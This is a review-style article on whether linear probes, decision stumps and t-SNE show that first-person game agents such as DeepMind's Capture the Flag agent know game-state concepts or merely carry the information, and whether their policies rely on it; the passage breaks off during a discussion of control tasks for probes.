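# Probing first-person game agents for game-state concepts, and whether their policies rely on them

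## First-person game agents, their memory, and how a probe reads it

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and collects a reward, and training adjusts its neural network to make actions that tend to bring reward more probable. In a first-person 3D game, the observation is the picture a human player would see on screen, and the actions are looking, moving and shooting. Many agents for such games carry a memory from step to step in a vector of numbers called the hidden state. From these numbers researchers can often recover game-state concepts, which are facts about the game that a person would name, such as whether a teammate holds the flag, an enemy is near, or the agent is in its own base. The game engine can supply the true value of each concept at every moment.

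To recover a concept, researchers record the agent's hidden states and train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the concept from them. If the probe predicts well, the hidden states carry information about the concept. The policy, the part of the agent that turns the hidden state into action probabilities, may or may not rely on that information. Researchers disagree about how much accurate decoding reveals about whether it does.

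### Why these agents need a memory

A player in a first-person game sees only part of the game state at a time, unlike a chess player, who sees the whole position. *DRLViz* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019) presents a visual tool for inspecting agents' memories and applies it to an agent in the game Doom with a 90-degree field of view. The agent must gather four items in a fixed order, and picking up the wrong one kills it immediately. The right move therefore depends on which items it already has and where it passed the others, and its current view may show neither.

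*Deep Reinforcement Learning From Raw Pixels in Doom* (Hafner, 2016) formally defines partial observability. At step t the game is in a true state s<sub>t</sub>, and the agent receives an observation x<sub>t</sub> drawn from O(s<sub>t</sub>), which may leave out most of that state. The policy π(a<sub>t</sub> | x<sub>0</sub>, …, x<sub>t</sub>) gives the probability of each action a<sub>t</sub> given every observation so far. If the observation always equalled the state, the agent could act on the latest one alone. Otherwise, it needs a memory of earlier observations.

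Even a flat game can have this problem. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, point out that a single frame of Pong shows the ball's position but not its velocity. Earlier agents took in the last four frames at once, which is enough to recover the velocity but leaves out anything older. Hausknecht and Stone instead used a recurrent layer, whose output at each step becomes part of its input at the next. They gave the agent one frame at a time and blanked the screen at random on half the steps, and it still played well.

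Agents can do some tasks without memory even when the tasks seem to require it. *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) trained agents in 3D mazes where a single view is often ambiguous. When the maze and its goal stayed the same, agents with no memory were competitive with a basic recurrent agent, perhaps because they reacted to familiar views or followed the walls. Partly for this reason, the paper also tested mazes where the goal moved from game to game.

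### The test beds and the rules of Capture the Flag

DeepMind Lab, one of the two platforms that matter most here, is a research environment that Beattie, Leibo and colleagues (2016) built from the engine of Quake III Arena, a 1999 shooter. The engine pauses after each observation until the agent acts. It supplies pixels and reward and, on request, depth and velocity. The levels include gathering fruit, finding goals in mazes, and laser tag against scripted opponents. In some laser-tag levels, the opponents' colours change at random each game so that an agent cannot learn to detect them by colour alone. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) lists DeepMind Lab as freely available but no longer actively maintained.

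ViZDoom plays a similar role, using the 1993 game Doom. Kempka, Wydmuch and colleagues (2016), in *ViZDoom*, also considered Quake III but rejected it, partly because it offered no scripting. Their platform lets researchers design their own maps, monsters and rewards, and it can run at nearly 7,000 frames a second on one processor core, compared with 35 in the ordinary game. According to the Farama Foundation's *GameState* page in the ViZDoom documentation, the engine can also supply true labels, including the name, category ("Monster", "Weapon"), position and velocity of objects in the game world, and a box around each labelled object in the picture. Researchers still use ViZDoom. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in 3D Environments through Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a recent example, notes that a scenario's designer can define further internal variables and read them out.

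The best-known probing study is *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* by Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), who trained DeepMind's "For The Win" (FTW) agent to play Capture the Flag in DeepMind Lab, in teams of two. Each team has a flag at its base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. A player picks up the opposing flag by touching it, then captures it by carrying it home and running into their own flag. A player can capture only while their own flag is at its base, so neither team can score when both flags are away.

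Players can also tag an opponent with a disc-firing gadget, which sends the opponent back to their base after a delay. A tagged flag carrier drops the flag, which returns to its base at once if a player from the team that owns it touches it, but an opponent who touches it picks it up and can keep carrying it. Every game takes place on a randomly generated indoor or outdoor map, and the agents have no communication channel.

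Much of the game happens out of a player's sight. A teammate may pick up a flag on the far side of the map, behind several walls. But the players' screens also have a status display, with symbols drawn over the game view that show their team, their shield and the status of the flags. Some facts that seem to require memory or inference may therefore be visible in the corner of the screen.

### One step, from pixels to an action

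Jaunet and colleagues describe their Doom agent in enough detail to follow a single step through it.

1. The game delivers a colour picture of 112 by 64 pixels, which comes to 21,504 numbers.
2. Three convolutional layers process the picture. A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image, and each filter responds to one local pattern, such as an edge or a patch of colour. The result is 32 feature maps of 10 by 4 values, which a further layer turns into a feature vector f<sub>t</sub>.
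3. A recurrent layer combines f<sub>t</sub> with the previous hidden state to produce the new one: h<sub>t</sub> = Ψ(h<sub>t−1</sub>, f<sub>t</sub>). Here the layer is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), in which learned gates set how much of the old memory to keep and how much to overwrite. The hidden state has 128 values, each between −1 and 1.
4. A final layer forms a weighted sum of those 128 values for each of five movement actions, and a softmax function turns the five sums into probabilities.

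Agents in this family also output a value estimate, a prediction of future reward used to judge actions during training. In the maze agents of Mirowski and colleagues, the policy and the value estimate are separate linear layers on top of the same hidden state. The hidden state could therefore encode a concept because it helps predict reward, even if the policy doesn't use it to choose actions. For example, "the opponents have our flag" might well predict lower reward whatever the agent does next.

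The last layer of the Doom agent computes five weighted sums of the 128 numbers in the hidden state, and the action probabilities depend only on those sums. The hidden state can therefore shift in at least 123 independent directions without changing the action probabilities at that step. Such a shift can still have an effect later, because h<sub>t</sub> feeds into h<sub>t+1</sub>.

The FTW agent has the same basic structure with more components. It receives an 84 by 84 pixel image 15 times a second, or 4,500 times a game, and chooses among 540 combinations of turning, moving, jumping and tagging. Its recurrent part has two LSTM layers (long short-term memory, an older relative of the GRU). The fast one updates at every step, while the slow one updates at an interval that starts between 5 and 20 steps and changes during training. The agent also has an external memory module. The "hidden state"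 that Jaderberg and colleagues probe consists of the values of both LSTMs together. The policy and the value estimate both use a randomly sampled vector rather than these values directly. A linear transformation of the fast LSTM's state sets the mean and spread of the distribution from which the agent samples that vector.

### How to make a probe

To probe the agent, Jaderberg and colleagues wrote 40 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do I have the flag?", and asked each one about five moments ranging from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, which gave 200 concepts. They then let the agent play, recorded its hidden states, and took the true answer to every question from the game engine. The data covered 4.5 million game situations, equal to the number of steps in 1,000 full games.

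For each concept one then fits a logistic regression:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(u) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−u</sup>).

Here h is the hidden state, w holds one weight for each of its values, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the concept is true. Fitting finds the w and b that minimize the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where y is 1 if the concept is true and 0 if it is false. This loss penalizes a confident wrong answer much more than an uncertain one. The DeepMind team used a balanced version of the regression, which normally means giving the true cases and the false cases the same total weight, so that the few true cases of a rare concept still affect the fit.

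Training the probe does not change the agent. In an earlier study of this type, Mirowski and colleagues trained a linear decoder to predict which of 50 to 135 maze locations an agent occupied, and they stress that the decoder "can only see the representation exposed by the model, not change it". An auxiliary loss, by contrast, does change the network, because it adds a prediction target during the agent's training.

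Keeping the probe simple matters because a powerful classifier could work out the concept from simpler information in the hidden state, so its success would reflect its own computation rather than the agent's. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of the method, reports the common belief that a linear probe finds features the original model uses, while a more complex one may find features it does not use. It also cautions that the implications of a successful probe are less obvious than they seem.

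### Testing on whole games

A probe must be tested on data outside its training set, but choosing the test steps at random doesn't work for video games because neighboring steps are too similar. Consecutive steps of the FTW agent are a fifteenth of a second apart, so the picture barely changes between them, and the answer to "Does my teammate hold the flag?" usually stays the same.

Jaderberg and colleagues split the data by episode, so that all steps of a game go into the same one of three piles, and each pile takes its turn as the test set. If individual steps were shuffled into three equal piles instead, each neighbour of a test step would have a two-in-three chance of landing in the training data, and about eight test steps in nine would have at least one immediate neighbour there. The probe could then score well by matching each test step to a nearly identical training step, or by recognising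 the walls of a particular map if the teammate happened to hold the flag for most of the game on that map, but neither method would work in a new game.

### Scoring with AUROC

The usual score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC (the Capture the Flag paper writes AUCROC). It is the chance that the probe gives a higher p to a randomly chosen moment when the concept was true than to a randomly chosen moment when it was false. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect probe scores 100%.

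Take five invented moments and the concept "my teammate holds the flag":

| Moment | Concept true? | Probe's p |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.9 |
| B | yes | 0.6 |
| C | no | 0.7 |
| D | no | 0.3 |
| E | no | 0.1 |

Two true moments and three false ones make six pairs. A scores above C, D and E. B scores above D and E but below C. The probe orders five pairs out of six correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. (A tie would count as half.)

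AUROC depends only on the order of the p values. Halving every p in the table leaves the AUROC at 83%, but with a cut-off of 0.5 the probe would then output "no" every time, and its accuracy would drop from 80% to 60%. AUROC is also useful for rare concepts. If a concept is true on one step in fifty, a probe that always outputs "no" is 98% accurate but has an AUROC of 50%.

A score of 50% is still a low baseline, because even an untrained network's hidden state carries some information about the image, which a probe may detect. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore also probed a randomly initialised agent. A concept is decodable if a probe predicts it from the hidden state well above a stated baseline, so whether it counts as decodable can depend on the baseline chosen.

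### Present, decodable, relied on

Three claims about a concept are easy to run together, and "my teammate holds the flag" shows the difference.

The status display shows flag status, so a classifier trained on the pixels might recover this concept with no agent involved. One way to check is to compare each probe on the agent's memory with a baseline probe on the raw observation, as *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does for a recurrent agent in a box-pushing game. In a small fixed maze with 50 locations, Mirowski and colleagues could decode position with 88.6% accuracy from the hidden state of an agent with an LSTM and 64.3% from the visual features of an agent with no memory, so much of the position information that might be mistaken for memory was available from the current view.

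A probe tests whether a concept can be decoded from the agent's hidden state. A failure is less informative than a success, because the network may store the concept in a form that the chosen probe cannot pick up. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes this point about language models, and it also holds for game agents.

Finally, the policy may rely on the concept. This is a causal claim: changing how the hidden state encodes "my teammate holds the flag" would change the agent's actions in the way the concept predicts. The agent might, for example, stop heading for a flag that is no longer there. Recordings of ordinary play cannot establish this, however accurate the probe. Testing it requires an intervention, which means deliberately changing the hidden state during play. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) fitted linear probes to the hidden states of networks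 that predict how Atari games unfold, then shifted those states along the directions the probes had found.

Jaderberg and colleagues define an agent as having knowledge of a piece of information if a linear probe can decode it from the hidden state with sufficient accuracy. The opposing view is that decoding shows only that the information is available. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that a network can encode "leftover" information that later computation never uses, and *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats the distinction between availability and causal use as well established.

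The two views part on four points:

- whether something other than learned knowledge, such as the status display, could account for the Capture the Flag results;
- whether agents that encode a concept better also play better;
- whether single hidden-state values that track a concept matter to behaviour;
- whether changing the encoded concept changes what the agent does.

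## The case that a decodable concept is something the agent knows

The best evidence for treating decodable concepts as knowledge comes from the Capture the Flag study. Jaderberg and colleagues hypothesized that agents that play this well have probably learned a rich representation of the game. They tested this with linear probes, and counted a concept as known if a probe could recover it accurately from the agent's hidden state. By that standard, the FTW agent knew a good deal about the flags, the two bases and its teammate, although nobody had trained it to predict facts about them.

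### How the agents learned to play

DeepMind trained 30 agents together as one another's teammates and opponents. For each two-against-two game, the system picked one agent at random and drew three more, favouring those of similar strength. An agent that the first would beat two times in three was about 61% as likely to be drawn as an evenly matched one. Each agent played about 450,000 games, or two billion steps. Synced (2019), a technology news site, equates this to roughly four years of human play.

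Agents whose only reward was the win or loss at the end of 4,500 steps failed to learn, so the FTW agents have an internal reward. The game registers points for 13 kinds of event, and each agent has its own weight for each kind. Some events involve the agent directly, such as picking up the flag or tagging an opponent. Others may happen out of its sight, such as a teammate picking up a flag or the opponents capturing one.

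The reward at step t is r<sub>t</sub> = **w**(ρ<sub>t</sub>), where ρ<sub>t</sub> is the event at that step and **w** is the agent's table of weights. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network to maximise the expected sum of γ<sup>t</sup>r<sub>t</sub>, with γ = 0.99. A reward 100 steps away (just under seven seconds) counts for 37% as much as an immediate one.

A slower process adjusts the reward weights. The system occasionally compares two agents, and if one is clearly weaker, replaces its network, reward weights and training settings with copies of the stronger agent's, randomly changing some of the copied values by 20%. Reward weights that help agents win therefore spread through the population. Early in training, the agents had a large weight on picking up the opposing flag. That weight later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opposing capture both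 doubled. Because the agents copy one another, the population is more like one family than 30 independent repetitions of the experiment.

The training also included two auxiliary losses. One trained the agent to predict reward from sequences of three observations, and the other trained it to control changes in the pixels on its screen. Neither loss used labels such as "my teammate holds the flag".

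The agent's slow LSTM forecasts the random vector that the policy uses to choose actions. Its fast LSTM revises that forecast with each new frame, and the training objective penalizes large revisions. Jaderberg and colleagues chose this design to promote the use of memory and coherent sequences of actions. They also gave the two LSTMs a shared external memory, where the agent can store records of earlier moments and read them later.

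### Skill beyond fast reactions

The resulting agents were very strong. On the Elo scale, a rating system that comes from chess, Synced gives the FTW agents about 1,600 points, strong human players 1,300 and average ones 1,050. Jaderberg and colleagues add up the ratings of a team's members and estimate that a team D points ahead wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−D/400</sup>).

Two FTW agents are 600 points ahead of two strong humans, which gives them a 97% chance of winning.

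Two professional games testers looked for weaknesses in the agents. On one fixed map, they could win consistently after six hours by studying the routes the agents preferred and coordinating captures around them. When the map changed every game, as in training, they won only 25% of the time.

Agents that won purely on reflexes would have little need for concepts such as "both flags are away from their bases". The FTW agents did have an advantage in reflexes. They tried to tag a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559 for humans, and their tagging accuracy was 80%, compared with 48%. But they still had a higher win rate than humans when the researchers discarded some of their successful tags to bring their accuracy down to human levels.

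*Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), DeepMind's announcement of the journal version, describes a later experiment in which agents trained with each observation delayed by 267 milliseconds. Strong human players won only 21% of their games against these agents, even though the two sides made similar numbers of tags. Something besides quick tagging must have contributed to the agents' success, and a good internal picture of the game is a natural candidate.

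### What the study counts as knowledge

The preprint sets no minimum probe accuracy for a concept to count as known. Knowledge in this sense therefore comes in degrees, and the definition is most useful for comparing agents or stages of training.

Using "the agent knows X" to mean that a linear probe can recover X also makes part of the conclusion true by definition, because any successful probe then establishes that the agent knows X. In ordinary speech, however, knowledge also guides action. A player who knows that a teammate has the flag will usually act differently from one who doesn't. The definition does not require X to affect what the agent does.

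The 200 features include "Did I see my teammate recently?" and "Will I be in the opponent's base soon?". Three-fold cross-validation on all of them requires fitting 600 probes for each agent.

The questions cover at most 20 frames into the past or future. That is 1.3 seconds if a frame is one of the agent's 15 steps per second, or a third of a second if it is one of the engine's 60 updates per second. Either way, a high score on a question about the past does not show that the agent remembers something from a minute ago.

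Whether the agent will soon be in the opponents' base depends partly on what it is about to do, so a probe that predicts this may detect something about its coming movements. But if the agent is walking through the base door, its current position and direction would be enough to predict that it will probably be inside a second later.

### Flags, bases and teammates

The preprint's main example is the concept "both flags are stray", which is true when both flags have been dropped away from their bases. A probe on the FTW agent's hidden state reached an AUROC of 91%, compared with 70% for a probe on an agent trained by self-play. Given pairs of moments, one when the concept is true and one when it is false, the FTW probe would rank 9 in 100 pairs in the wrong order, and the self-play probe 30.

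This concept is harder than "Do I have the flag?". The two flags may lie at opposite ends of the map, and the agent has a 90-degree view that walls often block. Without the on-screen status display, the agent would usually have to combine what it sees now with what it saw earlier. Jaderberg and colleagues cite the result as evidence that the FTW agent encodes facts about the past particularly well.

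The self-play agent is a serious baseline because it also learned to play the game. It trained against copies of itself and received the standard Quake points, such as six for capturing a flag and one for picking it up. But unlike the FTW agent, it had one LSTM instead of two, trained without a varied population, and used fixed reward weights. The gap of 21 percentage points therefore shows that the concept is easier to decode from the FTW agent's hidden state, but not which part of the design is responsible. A probe on two LSTMs may also have more inputs than a probe on one.

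Concepts became decodable in an order that seems sensible for a player learning the game. The agent first learned about its own base, then about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later about tagging and its teammate's situation. An agent can score by finding the other base and returning with the flag, even if it ignores its teammate, so the concepts most immediately useful for scoring appeared first.

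The bases may also have come first because they are easy to see. On indoor maps the red team's base is red, the blue team's is blue, corridors are yellow and other rooms are grey. The agent plays for either team, so to tell whether it is in its own base it has to combine the room's colour with its team's colour. That takes a little reasoning, but it is much easier than working out what a teammate is doing several rooms away.

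Jaderberg and colleagues summarise the growth of knowledge over training as a rising percentage. This percentage is the average of rescaled AUROC scores across the 200 features, not the share of concepts the agent has mastered. If the rescaling sets guessing to 0 and a perfect score to 100, as is usual, the 91% for stray flags becomes 82% and the baseline's 70% becomes 40%. An agent could raise its average by encoding many concepts slightly better, without any of them crossing a threshold.

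### Concepts that one unit can track

A linear probe can use every unit in the hidden state. Jaderberg and colleagues also looked for concepts that a single unit could predict. They recorded 100 of the agent's games against scripted opponents of medium skill, and for each concept they fitted a decision tree with only one split, often called a stump. Fitting a stump selects one unit and one threshold. The stump then predicts "yes" if the unit's value is on one side of the threshold and "no" if it is on the other.

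To choose the unit, the method minimises Gini impurity, a measure of how mixed a group is. If a fraction p of the moments in a group are true cases, its impurity is 2p(1 − p), which is 0 for a group of one kind and 0.5 for an even mixture. Suppose a teammate holds the flag in 200 of 1,000 moments, which gives an impurity of 0.32 before any split. Two invented units might divide these moments as follows:

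| | Moments above threshold | True cases among them | True cases below threshold | Impurity after split | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 190 | 185 | 15 | 0.04 | 98% |
| Unit B | 300 | 150 | 50 | 0.24 | 80% |

The stump would use unit A. Unit B carries some information, since half the moments above its threshold are true cases, compared with 7% below it, but predicting from it is no more accurate than answering "no" every time.

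Jaderberg and colleagues call a unit distinctly selective if its stump is more than 97% accurate over the 450,000 recorded steps. This threshold is hard to reach for a concept that is true about half the time and much easier to reach for a rare one.

The researchers found four distinctly selective units in the FTW agent and only two in the self-play baseline. One of the FTW agent's units tracks whether its teammate holds the opposing flag, and another tracks whether an opponent holds the agent's own flag. A diagram in the 2019 announcement also labels a unit for "agent is respawning", which means the agent has been tagged and is waiting to return to play.

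The preprint describes the teammate unit as active "if and only if" the teammate has the flag. This is somewhat stronger than the 97% test, which allows thousands of exceptions. The result is still striking, because nothing in the network's design reserves a unit for this fact, and an LSTM could have spread it across hundreds of values. Jaderberg and colleagues compare such units to "concept cells", neurons in the human brain that respond to a particular person or thing across very different pictures.

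The encoding of this concept also changed during training. After about 45,000 games, a probe could recover "my teammate holds the flag" only by combining many units. By about 200,000 games, one unit was enough. The network may also store the concept elsewhere, since a probe can succeed on one unit even when others carry the same information. And because the agents are related, a new population might not develop a similar unit.

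### Clusters and response maps

Probes and stumps both start from a concept that the researcher has chosen. t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data on a plane, works without any labels. It first converts the distances between hidden states into probabilities p<sub>ij</sub> that states i and j are neighbours. It then places one point on the plane for each state, computes similar probabilities q<sub>ij</sub> from the distances between points, and moves the points to minimise

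Σ p<sub>ij</sub> log(p<sub>ij</sub> / q<sub>ij</sub>).

This sum grows much more when two neighbouring states end up far apart on the plane than when two unrelated states end up close together. The picture is therefore a good guide to which states are near neighbours, but the distance between two separate clusters means little.

Jaderberg and colleagues coloured each point by the combination of flag status, the type of room the agent was in and whether it was respawning. Points of the same colour formed clusters. Since t-SNE did not use the colours, the clusters show that these facts account for large differences between hidden states. A linear probe cannot show this, because it can decode a concept that makes only a tiny difference to the hidden state. The self-play agent's clusters were much less coherent, especially for flag possession.

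The clusters could still have more than one explanation. If a symbol on the screen changes whenever a flag moves, and the network copies that symbol into its memory, the states before and after the change may also separate on the plane.

Response maps give a more detailed view. For each concept y, Jaderberg and colleagues calculated every unit's average value when y was true and subtracted its average when y was false:

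E[h | y = 1] − E[h | y = 0].

A unit that averages 0.8 when the teammate holds the flag and 0.1 otherwise has a response of 0.7. The researchers then made a separate two-dimensional map of each LSTM's units, placing units with similar responses close together. Different game situations produced visibly different patterns.

These averages don't separate concepts that tend to occur together. If teammates usually carry the flag while the agent is defending its own base, a unit that responds only to the base will also appear in the map for "my teammate holds the flag". Logistic regression can partly correct for this because it fits all the weights jointly. The maps are most useful for describing how activity differs between situations.

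### What the agent retrieves from memory

The agent's external memory provides evidence that doesn't require training a classifier, because the agent itself determines which stored moments to read. Jaderberg and colleagues recorded where the agent was when it stored each memory it later retrieved, on 1,000 generated maps, and compared the pattern with random reads from places it had visited earlier in the same game.

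By the end of training, the agent read memories from near its own base and from just outside the opponents' base more often than expected by chance. In one example game, it mostly recalled its recent path while exploring, but later, in almost the same situation, it recalled entering the opponents' base. The layout changes from game to game, so the agent could not have learned the positions of the base entrances in advance.

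Jaderberg and colleagues suggest that these memories help the agent find its way around unfamiliar maps. This is plausible, and their analysis comes closer than a probe to showing that the agent uses the information, because the network retrieves it during play and feeds it into the next hidden state. But the analysis does not show what the agent did differently because it recalled an entrance rather than some other place.

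### From decoding to knowledge

The argument that these agents know the decoded concepts depends heavily on how the encodings arose. The agents never received labels for the 200 features. Training changes a network in ways that lower its loss, and the agent's loss mostly concerns getting reward. If "my teammate holds the flag" becomes easier to decode over hundreds of thousands of games, and one unit eventually responds almost only to it, the natural explanation is that encoding it helped the agent play.

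The timing fits this account. The 2019 announcement includes a graph of skill during training, which can be set beside the changes reported in the preprint:

| Games played | What had changed |
|---|---|
| About 45,000 | A probe can decode "my teammate holds the flag" from many units together |
| About 100,000 | The FTW agents pass the average human rating |
| About 180,000 | They pass the strong human rating |
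| About 200,000 | One unit is enough to track "my teammate holds the flag" |

Knowledge and skill rose together, and the single unit appeared around when the agents overtook strong humans. But the concept was already decodable when the agents were weaker than average players. They may have had the information before they learned to use it well, or they may have used it from the start but lacked other skills. Skill and decodability also both improve with more training, which could explain why they rose together.

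If a concept can be decoded from only a few units, there is a more specific reason to suspect that the agent uses it. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of language models, argues that a probe restricted to a few units has little capacity to memorise patterns that merely correlate with a concept, so its success is a more reliable sign that the network represents the concept explicitly and uses it in later computation. A one-split tree is the extreme case because it uses a single unit and a threshold, so it cannot combine information from several units.

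This makes it less likely that the teammate concept is an accident of the probe. It is weaker evidence that the policy relies on the concept, because the agent was trained on several objectives, and information about flags could instead help it estimate value or predict rewards. The agents had no labels for the concepts, but their internal rewards did depend on related events, including a teammate picking up the flag.

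Jaderberg and colleagues go further than their definition of knowledge requires by concluding that the agents' compressed representation of the game state "enabled them to execute complex behavioural motifs". They support this causal claim mainly with a separate analysis of behaviour. They divided games into two-second segments, described each by facts such as the agent's room and the status of the flags, and sorted the segments automatically into 32 types. Some types matched familiar human tactics, including defending the home base and waiting in the opponents' base for their flag to reappear.

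Three of these behaviours also corresponded to particular regions of the t-SNE plot, so nearby hidden states went with similar situations and similar behaviour. One would expect this if the agent chose its tactics according to the situation it had recognised, but also if the situation independently affected both the hidden state's flag information and the agent's actions, for example through what was visible on the screen.

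The teammate unit shows how hard it is to connect a concept to a behaviour from recordings alone. The selective unit emerged at around 200,000 games. An obvious use for it would be following a teammate who has the flag, which the agents learned to do but had mostly stopped doing by the later part of training. If the policy still relied on the unit at the end, it was probably for another purpose, such as going to the opponents' base to wait for the next flag, but the published analysis does not identify one.

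### The journal version and the absence of hidden-state edits

The probe results here come from the 2018 preprint and its supplement. *Science* published the paper in May 2019 under a slightly different title, *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019). The accompanying announcement repeats the main findings about clusters and selective units. Its most important addition for this question is the experiment with delayed agents, which strengthens the case that their success required more than fast reactions. It also mentions initial success with the full version of Quake III Arena, including other game modes and maps that professionals play.

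Neither the preprint nor the announcement reports an edit to the agent's hidden state. The preprint includes a gradient analysis, which estimates how sensitive the policy, the value estimate and selected units are to small changes in the pixels. This doesn't test whether the policy relies on a concept, because that requires measuring how the encoded concept affects the agent's action.

The researchers did change the agents in other ways. In a version of the game without opponents, a pair of FTW agents captured 37 flags per match on average, while a pair trained without the two-speed memory captured 23. The memory design evidently affects performance, but removing it before training produces an agent with different experience and habits, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one concept. Discarding tags, as in the accuracy experiment, changes what happens after the agent has chosen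 its action.

The researchers could have tested the teammate unit directly by switching it to its "true" level while the teammate was not carrying the flag and watching whether the agent behaved as though a capture were about to happen. They could also have held it at its "false" level while the teammate carried the flag home. The preprint reports neither experiment, so its claim that the representation enabled the agents' tactics rests on the match between what the probes decode and how the agents play.

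## The case that a probe shows only what information is available

A probe's score depends on the recorded hidden states and on whether the concept was true at each moment, not on how the policy used those states to choose actions. Two agents could therefore have the same hidden states and the same probe score for every concept, yet choose their actions from different parts of those states. *Probing Classifiers* treats this disconnect between the probe and the original network as a main limitation of the method.

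Sceptics conclude that even a perfect probe shows only that information about a concept is available in the hidden state. They can accept that agents use many of the concepts that probes decode. They argue only that probes could score just as high if the agents didn't use those concepts.

### Two agents with the same probe score

Take two invented agents playing Capture the Flag, each with a hidden state of just two values, (f, c). The value f is 1 when the agent holds the flag and 0 otherwise, and c is 1 when the route bends left and 0 otherwise. Each agent turns left with probability sigmoid(logit), and they differ only in how they compute the logit:

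- agent A: logit = 2c
- agent B: logit = 2c − 3f

Agent A follows the route. Agent B also tends to follow it, but avoids turning left when it has the flag, perhaps because opponents often wait there.

A linear probe for "I hold the flag" can put all its weight on f, for example p = sigmoid(10f − 5). This gives 0.993 when the agent holds the flag and 0.007 when it doesn't, so the probe ranks every true case above every false one and has an AUROC of 100%. The same probe works perfectly on both agents, but their chances of turning left are quite different:

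| f (holds flag) | c (route bends left) | Agent A turns left | Agent B turns left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If c = 1 and f changes from 1 to 0, agent A's probability of turning left stays at 0.88, while agent B's rises from 0.27 to 0.88, so only agent B relies on the concept. More data, a better classifier or a stricter baseline would not help the probe distinguish the agents, because they differ only in the weights after the hidden state.

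### Information that training has no reason to remove

Agent A is less contrived than it may look, because training would not necessarily remove f, the fact it stores but never uses. Training adjusts each part of a network according to how small changes there affect the loss, and small changes in f have no effect on agent A's actions. Real agents have plenty of room for unused information. For example, most directions in the Doom agent's hidden state have no effect on its immediate choice of action.

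There is also a more general reason to expect unused information. If a hidden state h preserves the input x completely, some function g recovers the input, x = g(h). Any fact y = q(x) that can be computed from the input can then also be computed from the hidden state, as y = q(g(h)). Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that a flexible enough probe with enough data could learn any task from such a hidden state. For a game agent, the probe could learn the colour of the floor or the number of bushes in view, even if the policy used neither.

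Defenders of probing can reply that a linear probe is not flexible enough to do this, because it can only compute a weighted sum and the function q(g(h)) may be very complicated. A weighted sum of pixels is unlikely to identify an enemy at every distance and against every background, so if a weighted sum of hidden-state values does, the network has already done much of the computation needed to identify the enemy. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes whether information is present at all from whether it is linearly decodable.

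Defenders can also point to the untrained baseline, which shows how much of a concept's decodability comes from the architecture alone.

These replies largely answer the argument about preserved input, but they don't show why training made a concept easier to decode. This might have happened because the agent uses the concept, or as a by-product of learning something else. For example, filters that learn to detect doorways may also respond to enemies standing in them.

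### A concept the task never needed

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a network encodes a property that its training task does not require. Their networks read two sentences and decided whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained some networks on sentence pairs with a mixture of tenses and others on the same amount of control data, 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied in the control data, so it could not help a network choose the answer.

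The researchers then trained probes to tell past from present tense. For one of their recurrent networks, the accuracies were as follows:

| Word vectors at the start of training | Trained on mixed tenses | Trained on past tense only |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Random | 63.8% | 63.1% |

Guessing would score 50%. Probes could decode tense about equally well whether or not tense could have helped with the task. The table also shows that most of the information about tense came from pretrained word vectors, which the network had before it learned the task.

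The lower row is the closer comparison for game agents that learn from scratch, and it supports the sceptics less. Its 63% accuracy is well above chance but far below the scores that make probing results impressive. The result is also limited because the probes had a hidden layer of 200 units, which made them more flexible than the linear probes on the FTW agent. In addition, the automatic procedure for sorting sentences by tense agreed with the standard labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably entered the control dataset.

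A second experiment avoids the labelling problem. Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. In half of the strings, they inserted an irrelevant *c* at a random later position. Probes could still detect the *c* well above chance. Networks with smaller hidden states did the main task equally well but encoded less about the *c*, which suggests that spare capacity lets networks retain irrelevant information.

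This design could be used with game agents. A researcher could train one agent in a ViZDoom level where monsters attack, and another in a level where the same monsters are harmless and shooting them earns nothing. The researcher would then run both networks on the same recorded games and probe each for "a monster is near". If the scores were equal, the first agent's score would be no evidence that it used the concept. A much higher score for the first agent would support the defenders, because it would show that the concept becomes more decodable when it matters to the task. An untrained network cannot provide this comparison, because it has not learned any visual features.

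### How much of the success belongs to the probe

A probe is itself a trained model, so it may have learned the task rather than found the answer in the hidden state. Hewitt and Liang measured this with control tasks, which a probe can learn only by memorising. Their real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 part-of-speech tags, using the internal vectors of the language model ELMo. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. Because the tags were random, ELMo's vectors were unlikely to encode them, so a probe had to recognise each word and memorise its tag.

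They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

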